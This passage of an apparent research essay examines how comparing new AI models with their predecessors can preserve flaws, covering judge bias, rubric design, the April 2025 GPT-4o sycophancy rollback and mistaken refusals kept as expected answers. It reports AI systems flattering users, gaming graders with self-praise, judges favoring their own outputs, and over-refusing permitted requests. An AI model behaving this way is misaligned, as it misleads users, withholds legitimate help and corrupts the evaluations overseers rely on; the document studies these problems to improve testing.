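Suppose two models' replies differ only in whether they flatter. The comparison model flatters at a rate *g* and the candidate at a rate *r*. When exactly one of the two replies is candid, the judge picks it with probability *q*. If the two models flatter independently of each other, then

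*win rate = 50% + (q − 50%) × (g − r)*

Whether flattering less helps a candidate model in a comparison with its predecessor depends on the judge's preferences. For example, a predecessor might flatter 80% of the time and the candidate 10%. If the judge picks a candid reply over a flattering one 70% of the time, the candidate wins 64% of comparisons. If the judge does so only 40% of the time, the candidate wins 43%, less than the 50% a copy of the predecessor would win.

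When a developer uses the same comparison model to choose between two candidates, *g* cancels out. The gap between the candidates' win rates is (*q* − 50%) times the difference between their flattery rates. Under these assumptions, replacing a flattering comparison model with an honest one would not change which candidate had the higher win rate.

The choice of comparison model affects how accurately a test ranks a group of models. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five judges compare every pair among 22 models on 750 prompts, a total of 866,250 judgments. They then calculated the ranking that would result from using each model as the only comparison.

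With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best comparison model was Gemma 3 27B, which gave a ranking that differed from the full comparison on only 5 of the 231 pairs of models. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the group, with 21 pairs ordered differently. Accuracy was highest with comparison models of middling strength and lowest with the strongest and weakest ones.

Because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, those prompts reveal little about how the others compare with each other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative when two models get different verdicts against the same opponent. The informative share ranged from 45% with o3 as the opponent to 61% with o3 Mini. Reliably showing that one model beats another in 55% of informative comparisons takes 617 such comparisons, which requires 1,372 prompts with o3 as the opponent or 1,012 with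 o3 Mini.

Their advice to choose a middling model applies to leaderboards. When there is a natural baseline, such as an existing method that a new one is meant to improve on, they recommend comparing the two directly and drawing no conclusions about other pairs. A release decision is one such case, with the predecessor as the baseline.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues mainly measure whether a smaller test reproduces the ranking that the same judge would give after a full comparison. They don't examine inherited flaws. If the judge favors flattering answers, a well-chosen comparison model will only make the ranking reflect that bias more accurately. They also checked the rankings against votes by human users, but users can like flattery too.

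### Rubrics drawn from reference answers

The best evidence on rubrics drawn from existing replies comes from medicine. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a separate rubric for each training prompt, with or without a reference answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, with another model grading its replies. They tested the trained models on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

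| Source of the training score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Reference answers helped a great deal, adding 3.9 points when a model wrote the rubric and 7.8 points when the judge gave a single rating. The second setup resembles a rating scale with an example for only one level. Gunjal and colleagues note that the quality of the rubrics depends on the quality of the references, which in their setup come from experts or stronger models. They did not test references with a deliberate flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm bad references do.

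In one of their rubrics, a detail of the reference answer becomes a requirement. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents, then recommends starting with about 150 to be safe. The rubric makes "about 150" an essential criterion, so a reply that recommended a different cautious dose would fail it, even if a doctor would accept that dose.

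*Rubricon* (2026) describes an attempt to improve rubrics by comparing a model's reply with an expert's and turning the differences into criteria. The new criteria tended to treat the expert's particular choices as requirements. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, among code changes that work, those that resemble the reference solution score higher than those that solve the problem differently. If a rubric rewards resemblance even to a good reference, a rubric based on the predecessor's replies would probably reward the predecessor's habits, including its flattery.

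A bad criterion can matter even if it carries little weight. The training algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues used, called GRPO, samples a group of replies to each prompt and scores each reply relative to the rest:

*training signal = (reply's score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation*

Suppose half the replies in a group affirm the user's idea and half don't, and all of them meet every other criterion. If affirmation is worth a tenth of the total, the scores are 100% and 90%, the average is 95% and the standard deviation is 5 points. The replies that affirm the idea get a signal of +1 and the others −1. If affirmation is worth half the total, the scores are 100% and 50%, and the signals are still +1 and −1. The weight matters only when the replies also differ on something else.

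Testing a rubric on replies from several models can reveal bad criteria. Hasanbeig and colleagues did this for spreadsheet tasks, using attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5. AI reviewers audited 19 of the resulting repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. In 11 of the 19 cases, the reference solution was wrong. But some of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models shared. Replies from several models can expose one model's peculiarities, but they are less useful for catching a widespread habit such as flattery.

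*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) proposes a test for individual criteria. The test takes a reply that completes the task without meeting the criterion, edits it to meet the criterion, and asks a model which version is better. If the edit doesn't improve the reply, the method rejects the criterion. In one example, a criterion required two separate steps of reasoning to identify a prime number. Splitting a sound one-step explanation into two steps didn't improve it, so the method rejected the criterion.

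For the soup bar, the test would add praise for the idea to the candid reply. It would keep the criterion "affirms the user's idea" only if the comparison model rated the version with praise higher, so the result again depends on the judge.

### Criteria added by comparing two versions

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) describes a method that revises the rubric during training by comparing the current model with an older version. For each prompt, a language model reads replies from both versions, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into new criteria. The older version is the model either before this training began or at the previous training step. Neither is a deployed predecessor, but the comparison works the same way.

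The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval, a public test that compares each model with one fixed opponent. Judges tend to favor long replies, so the test also reports a win rate adjusted for length.

| Rubric used in training | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed, written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
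| With criteria from a single reply by the starting model | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| With criteria from comparison with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| With criteria from comparison with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Comparing two replies produced better criteria than reading one old reply. The improvement over the fixed rubric was 7.6 to 8.6 points, but only 2.4 to 3.5 points after adjusting for length. Using an older version for comparison did not hold the new one back.

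However, the method can't add a criterion for something both replies omit, because its instructions require the model that writes the criteria to base each new one on one of the two replies, not on its own knowledge. If both versions praise the soup bar and neither mentions the rent, no new criterion can cover the rent. If only the older version flatters, the new criterion could be "affirms the user's idea" or "checks whether sales cover the rent", depending on which difference the criteria-writing model treats as an advantage.

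Rezaei and colleagues designed the method for flaws that appear during training, such as self-praise meant to impress the grader. This habit is easy to spot when the model's replies are compared with those of an older version that lacks it.

### When an earlier model is the judge

A judge can pass on a flaw even if the developer never shows it any of the predecessor's replies. The judge may make the same mistakes as the candidate, or it may favor text that resembles its own, a bias researchers call self-preference.

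Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested what happens when one model both writes the training data and judges the result. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer 30,000 prompts each, and fine-tuned a separate student on each set of answers. The teachers then judged contests between the students. For each student, Li and colleagues calculated

*leakage = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) ÷ that average*

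and averaged the result over the two students in a contest. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage is 20%.

| Relation between the judge and the author of the training text | Average leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The author was itself trained on the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
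| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

These figures are for GPT and Gemini judges with students built on Mistral-7B. The second row is the most relevant to a series of releases. In it, one student learned from the judge's text and then wrote the training text for another, and the judge still favored the second student almost as much. The third row includes GPT-4 Turbo judging a student of its successor, GPT-4o.

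Leakage was close to zero when the two teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which could mean that neither favored its own student. The formula only measures disagreement between judges, so two judges that both favored flattery would also show no leakage.

Much of the effect seems to come from style. Leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the replies to neutralize their style, even though the judges could not reliably recognize their own students' writing. Leakage was also lower, at 5.2%, when students learned from a teacher's choices between pairs of replies instead of imitating its text.

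Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at shared mistakes instead of shared ancestry. Their measure of similarity builds on this formula:

*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

In the simplest version, two models count as agreeing on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of questions by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a similarity of 0.5. The full version also uses the models' probabilities and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

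Nine judges then marked free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because better models resemble good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right against 41%.

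This can happen without favoritism. A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it would have answered itself, so it will tend to accept a wrong answer it would also have given. A predecessor acting as judge could likewise approve its own old mistakes and mark the corrections as errors.

Judges can favor their own replies even when the criteria are clear. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed failed criteria in its own replies and in unrelated models' replies. On coding problems, most judges made this error more often with their own replies, and GPT-5's rate was 20 times as high. However, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, and such a ratio can be very large when errors on other models' code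 are rare. A model that has written a subtle bug may also miss it when grading the code.

On HealthBench, where the criteria call for more judgment, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did, and the largest distortion for any model was 10 points. The Claude and Llama judges showed no self-preference there. Criteria about communication were more vulnerable than criteria about accuracy, which suggests that grading for flattery may be vulnerable too. In a separate test of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did. Removing the rubric changed a judge's preferred answer in only 8.5% of pairs.

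### How much of the effect is favoritism

A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may simply be unable to see that it is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They count as self-preference only the excess:

*self-preference = support for its own wrong answer − support for another model's wrong answer*

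Roytburg and colleagues tested for self-preference by comparing a model's support for its own wrong answers with its support for other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers to mathematics problems 32.9% support on average, but it gave other models' wrong answers 4.7 points more, so it showed no self-preference on that test. On a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% support, 19.3 points more than it gave others'. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained after this control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. They conclude that self-preference exists but that researchers have often looked for it in the wrong models.

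Other recent results suggest a smaller effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after controlling for quality. Kimi K2.6, the judge that seemed to favor itself most, also received some of the highest marks from nearly all the others. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that judges did not consistently favor models from their own family, though it used only two judges. Some judges underrate themselves. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), self-ratings ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings (GPT-4o) to 90% above them (GLM-4-Flash).

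These results weaken the argument that a predecessor would favor its successor because the two are related. They are much weaker evidence that it would be a safe judge. The Llama model in the mathematics test showed no self-preference, but about a third of the answers it favored were wrong, regardless of who wrote them. Similarly, a judge that can't tell flattery from good advice will reward every flattering candidate, including one from another company.

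A judge from an unrelated model family should reduce favoritism, but it will correct a shared weakness only if it doesn't have that weakness too. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a judge without the weakness may be getting harder to find. A panel of judges has the same limitation. Pombal and colleagues found that majority votes reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a consensus preserves any bias that most of the judges share.

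A developer can check for a shared weakness by giving the judge pairs of replies in which experts have already identified the candid one. The share it gets right estimates *q* in the win-rate formula, and anything below 50% means the judge would penalize a candidate for flattering less. Developers can also partly correct a judge's scores. When GPT-4 judged replies from models trained on its own output, Li and colleagues used a separate set of examples to adjust its scores, which cut its bias relative to human verdicts from 17.8 points to 7.3. Instructing GPT-4 to avoid the bias did not help.

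## When sycophancy persists from one version to the next

In April 2025, users' votes helped a more sycophantic version of GPT-4o win its comparison with the version it was to replace. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and restored the earlier version, which was less sycophantic. But OpenAI's later measurements suggest that the earlier version still flattered users far more than necessary.

### How the April 2025 update passed its tests

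The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

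*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the release decision, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update, then A/B tested the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety with some users. Employees called the winning version HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it each day. Offline evaluations of its behavior also generally looked good.

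The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. Anthropic had been testing its own models for sycophancy since 2022, but OpenAI had no launch test for it that could have settled the matter, and went with the users' ratings.

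OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, and the restoration took about a day.

The A/B test compared the new model with its predecessor and favored the worse of the two. If the old version flatters in 30% of its replies and the new one in 60%, and users pick the candid reply 40% of the time when only one reply flatters, the win-rate formula from the previous section gives the new version 53% of comparisons. A small gain in helpfulness could produce the same figure.

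The testers' unease also came from knowing the old model, but they looked at what had changed, not just at which version people liked. If OpenAI had insisted on an explanation for the change in tone before launch, it might well have found the flattery. OpenAI has since promised to let such doubts block a launch even when A/B results look good.

Monitoring for a specific kind of change can catch a problem quickly. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company rolled back an update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI meant the update to improve the length of replies, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags.

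### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the restored version, which employees called GG, as having "more balanced behavior". GG was more balanced than HH, but it dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. GG was one of those updates, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

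OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 (lower is better) for the most recent GPT-4o on prompts resembling real traffic. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. OpenAI's release notes list no retraining of GPT-4o between the rollback and August, only new instructions about image generation, so the model that scored 0.145 was probably GG.

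These scores may overstate GPT-5's improvement, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model can learn to score well without becoming less sycophantic in general. But sycophancy also fell in early tests with real users, where it was 69% less prevalent with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less prevalent among paying users. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so the 75% figure could mean a fall from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%.

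If OpenAI had required only that GPT-5 be no more sycophantic than GPT-4o, a model with nearly three times GPT-5's sycophancy score would have passed. GPT-5 scored much lower because OpenAI trained it directly against sycophancy.

In the meantime, GG was the default model for hundreds of millions of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The reporters do not tie each case to a version of the model, but the cases show why it mattered which version OpenAI restored.

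### Why a flattering baseline tends to last

The simplest explanation is that people like flattery, and some evidence supports this. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that the human preference datasets used in training reward sycophantic replies.

Other evidence suggests that people like flattery only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest or share money, and had some of them consult a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial inclination. When instructed to be more sycophantic, it was 59 points more likely to do so. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that fewer of them wanted to use it again.

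Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. If so, user preference would count against a candidate that flattered much more or much less than its predecessor. The claim about less flattering candidates is conjecture, since they did not test a less sycophantic chatbot. HH's success in its A/B test does not fit the idea neatly, but HH had other improvements, and OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback may miss users growing tired of praise over time.

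Sycophancy is also spread thinly over many topics. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Requests for guidance made up about 6% of all conversations, so this comes to roughly one conversation in 185. A test set drawn from ordinary traffic would contain few such cases, and a modest rise would be hard to see. (Flattery about people's code or essays would come on top of this.)

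Developers may count "no increase" in sycophancy as a success even if the predecessor was already sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend toward greater sycophancy over time. This is good evidence that companies are not competing to make their models more and more flattering. But sycophancy would also stay at the same level if every company held each new model to the standard of its last one, or if human raters kept rewarding the same behavior.

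Sycophancy that stays at the same level is not necessarily disastrous. People with opposite inclinations ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together when they consulted the ordinary chatbot than when they decided without it. Conlon and Schwardmann think this is because the chatbot's advice, though slanted, contained useful information.

### The demand for GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it made the new model the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Users complained so strongly that Altman announced the next day that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to offer it (quoted in Willison, 2025).

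Many of the complaints about GPT-5 were unrelated to praise. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025), users found its answers to even simple questions shorter and less engaging, called it slow, and objected to tighter limits on the number of prompts.

Others missed the old model itself. Some users told OpenAI that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* points out that people without delusions about AI can form powerful bonds with a model. It argues that companies should give users at least several months to move to a new one, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. That seems reasonable, because a sudden withdrawal can hurt someone who relies on a model for company, even if the replacement gives better advice.

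People had also built work around a model's particular behavior. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer about to release a product built on GPT-5 objected that the model was changing again. The developer wanted stability and less praise, and complained that "Great question!" had begun to appear in replies. Users can therefore want a model to stay the same without wanting it to flatter them, but a count of users asking for the old version back would not distinguish between these reasons.

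Commercial pressure also favored the old personality. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. One point in HH's favor had been that users were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after 15 days' notice, but kept it available to developers through the API, which lets other software use the model. It gave longer notice for later retirements, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

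### "No rise in sycophancy"

OpenAI also responded to the complaints by announcing a warmer version of GPT-5 in mid-August 2025, which would use small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes OpenAI as saying, "Internal tests show no rise in sycophancy compared to the previous GPT-5 personality."

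The baseline was fairly good. GPT-5 had scored 0.052 at its launch about a week earlier, so if the internal tests were similar, the warmer version was still far less sycophantic than GPT-4o. But the announcement gave no figures and did not describe the tests.

Whether tests detect sycophancy that persists between versions depends on what they count as sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* noted that OpenAI did not explain how praising what users type differs from sycophancy. "Good question" is a fair response to a good question, but it becomes flattery when a model says it in response to every question. A grader that treats the phrase as ordinary politeness would record no change in sycophancy, however often the phrase appeared.

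Small tests can also miss a rise in sycophancy. If 5% of the old version's replies are sycophantic and 6% of the new version's are, a comparison of 1,000 replies from each would usually fail to detect the difference. When a test finds no rise, the rate may have stayed the same, or the test may have been too small to detect the change.

Two months later, OpenAI published scores on new absolute tests for the version of August 15, which from its date probably had the warmer personality. The tests cover unhealthy emotional dependence and conversations in which users show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. These problems are related to sycophancy but not identical to it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of replies that stayed within the company's rules:

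| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores do not show how the models perform in ordinary conversations. OpenAI did not publish scores for the launch version, and the warmer personality may have made no difference. Still, comparing two August versions would not have revealed a weakness that both had.

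### Sycophancy against a human baseline

The advice people give is an obvious fixed standard. Cheng and colleagues collected 3,027 personal questions with human answers and gave the same questions to eight models, including GPT-4o. Another copy of GPT-4o labeled all the answers, and three human annotators who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels.

| Behavior | Average of eight models | Human answers |
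|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges instead of advising directly | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping or thinking | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | 90% | 60% |

Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The top comment on each post had judged the writer to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer in 42% of these cases, and individual models ranged from 18% to 65%.

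A human baseline has the advantage of staying fixed when a company releases a new model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) rescored the human answers and got similar figures: 19.3% for reassurance, 18.7% for indirect language and 63.3% for accepting assumptions. Anyone who compares models this way must access them all by the same route, because *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested models from four companies and found different rates in the chat product and the API.

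Cheng and colleagues are right not to treat the human answers as correct. Strangers on the internet can be brusque, and a model that reassures a grieving person more often than they do is not necessarily at fault. The Reddit result is harder to dismiss, because the models found no fault with people whom others had judged to be in the wrong.

### Current rates, with warmth scored separately

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives each conversation two scores to avoid counting warmth as sycophancy. One covers sycophancy, such as giving in to pressure or praising more than the facts justify. The other covers whether the model acknowledges the feelings and circumstances users have shared and leaves personal decisions to them. A second model plays a user who pushes for a preferred answer over five messages.

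Eight models from 2026 failed sycophancy tests at rates ranging from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five of them failed in about half the scenarios or more. These rates are far higher than everyday use would produce, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. There is also no human baseline for comparison. The results still show that sycophancy has persisted in models since GPT-4o.

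Ninety-four percent of the failures the grader cited came after the first reply. A developer who compared only the opening replies of two versions would miss nearly all of them.

The researchers then changed the models' instructions:

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold or dismissive | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
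| Standard | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Be accurate and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Instructing the models to put accuracy first nearly eliminated sycophancy but made both models colder. Asking for both accuracy and warmth cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models tested this way, and made none of them colder. The researchers had tuned these instructions to their own scoring rules, so the result may not carry over to other tests, but it suggests that a new model can keep much of an old one's warmth while dropping much of its flattery.

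Anthropic's figures for its own models show why it helps to have both a comparison with the predecessor and a fixed scale. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 for sycophancy in Anthropic's automated audit, against 1.77 for Opus 5, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The difference is 10% of Opus 5's score, but 22% of the distance between that score and 1. Both averages are low, though an average can hide a few severe cases.

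Whether a sycophancy rate counts as low can depend on the models available at the time. Anthropic had considered Opus 4.1's rates very low, so matching them would once have looked like an excellent result. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1.

### Continuing the old model's conversations

A predecessor can influence its successor without any training, because its replies remain in users' conversations. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. A model treats the earlier replies in a conversation as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. If the predecessor has spent 20 messages praising a user's soup bar, the new model is likely to keep praising it.

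In late 2025, Anthropic tested newer models by having them continue real conversations between users and older ones. It ran one test on sycophancy and another on conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm.

| Model | Corrected course (sycophancy test) | Responded appropriately (suicide and self-harm test) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Not reported | 36% |
| Opus 4.5 | 10% | 91% |
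| Sonnet 4.5 | 16.5% | 73% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 37% | Not reported |

An unknown share of the test conversations needed no correction, because Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations without selecting those in which the old model had gone wrong. Opus 4.5's 10% score on sycophancy therefore doesn't mean that it flattered users in the other 90% of cases. Anthropic still saw significant room for improvement in all three models. It attributes Haiku 4.5's higher score to training that emphasized pushback, which testers sometimes found excessive. Anthropic reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks this probably explains the lower score.

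For its April 2026 study, Anthropic chose conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and it also improved on other topics. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on invented conversations modeled on the ways users push back, but it does not credit the improvement to that training alone because so much else had changed between the two models.

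When a new model continues a conversation its predecessor began, some of its flattery is probably entrenchment, since the same model would presumably flatter less in a new conversation. A developer could measure this by having the model continue each conversation twice, once with the predecessor's replies and once with candid replies in their place. The difference in flattery rates would be the effect of the predecessor's replies. Entrenchment also affects release tests that replay users' conversations, because old flattery in the transcript can make a candidate seem more like its predecessor than it would in a new conversation.

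### When a continuity test guards against sycophancy

GG would have been a good standard for judging HH, because rewarding closeness to GG would have limited the rise in flattery. It would have been a poor standard for judging GPT-5, because the same reward, acting like the KL penalty described earlier, would have kept some of the old flattery.

A continuity test can guard against sycophancy only if the candidate could be worse than its predecessor. The test must also measure flattery itself, or at least lead someone to read the replies that have changed, and it should use conversations long enough for users to push back. Someone must be able to stop the release because of the result. HH was worse than GG, but the only measured comparison with users tested what they liked, and the people who noticed the change could not stop the launch.

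A continuity test preserves sycophancy when the predecessor flatters users, the candidate would otherwise flatter them less, and the test scores the candidate lower for that difference. A user vote can have the same effect, even when matching the old model isn't an explicit goal, if users have come to like how much the old model praises them.

A developer can't tell which situation it is in without an absolute measurement of the predecessor, and OpenAI had not made such a measurement part of its launch process when it restored GG. With this measurement, a developer can also choose what should stay the same. It might require a candidate to match the predecessor's record of acknowledging what users are going through, but set no limit on how much more often the candidate may tell users they are wrong.

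## When bad refusals are kept as correct behavior

Refusals are easier to recognize than flattery. Many open with an apology, so a simple program can count them, and a cautious developer may take each one as a sign that the safety training works. A mistaken refusal can therefore easily end up in a test as the right answer.

### How a refusal becomes the expected answer

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The developer's rules allow an answer, but the predecessor refuses. If the developer saves the predecessor's replies and checks that later versions behave the same way, a new model that warns the user about bleach and ammonia will fail the test.

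The developer might also train a classifier on the predecessor's decisions, labeling the prompts it refused as unsafe and the ones it answered as safe. The classifier could then filter the candidate's training data or block users' requests. Scattered mistakes might average out, but if the predecessor refused nearly every question that mentioned poison, the classifier would learn to label such questions unsafe, including ones the predecessor never received.

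Some safety tests give full marks to any refusal, which is reasonable if every prompt in the test is harmful. But a test built from prompts that the predecessor refused will include the question about cleaners, and a candidate can earn marks on that question only by refusing.

An answer key can contain a mistaken refusal even when the refusal didn't come from a predecessor model. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of a benchmark involving an airline that doesn't allow changes to basic economy bookings. The expected answer was to refuse such a change, but Claude Opus 4.5 found a legitimate way to make it by upgrading the cabin first and then changing the flights.

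The reverse also happens when the predecessor helped with something it should have declined. Its reply becomes the expected answer, and a candidate that declines seems to over-refuse. Illegal drugs were Claude Opus 4.7's weakest area on harmful requests, and Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 gave harmless replies there about 10 percentage points more often. A test that treated Opus 4.7's replies as correct could have recorded that improvement as a rise in over-refusal.

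Distillation can also preserve refusals limited to certain topics, as described earlier, but in that case the developer has at least not declared them correct.

### An example with 120 refusals

Suppose the predecessor refused 120 prompts in a test set. Reviewers apply the developer's rules and find that 70 of those refusals were mistaken and 50 were right. The candidate answers 80 of the 120 prompts.

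| Reviewers' verdict on the old refusal | Candidate answers | Candidate refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Right | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 80 | 40 | 120 |

The candidate agrees with the predecessor on only 40 prompts, or 33%, so a developer that required even 50% agreement would reject it. But of the 80 changed responses, 65 correct a failure and 15 introduce one, which raises the share of prompts handled correctly from 42% to 83%.

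These counts still don't settle whether the candidate is better. Refusing the question about cleaners usually costs the user a few minutes, while helping someone poison a relative could cost a life. If a new failure does *w* times as much harm as a mistaken refusal, then

*net benefit = 65 − 15w*

The candidate is better than its predecessor only if *w* is below about 4.3. This comparison is still crude because it gives all 15 failures the same weight. Fourteen of them might reveal only what is already in library books, while the last gives working instructions for a biological weapon, which would outweigh all 65 corrections.

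Besides accepting the candidate or keeping the predecessor, the developer can look for what the 15 failures have in common, then retrain the candidate on that topic or add a safeguard for it. This can preserve most of the corrections, whereas keeping the predecessor would bring back 65 mistaken refusals.

The test set also misses the candidate's new mistaken refusals, because it contains only prompts that the predecessor refused. Suppose the predecessor rightly answered another 880 prompts and the candidate refuses 5% of them. Those 44 new mistakes would cancel most of the 65 corrections, and the developer would find them only by also sampling prompts that the predecessor answered.

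### When the right kind of answer changes

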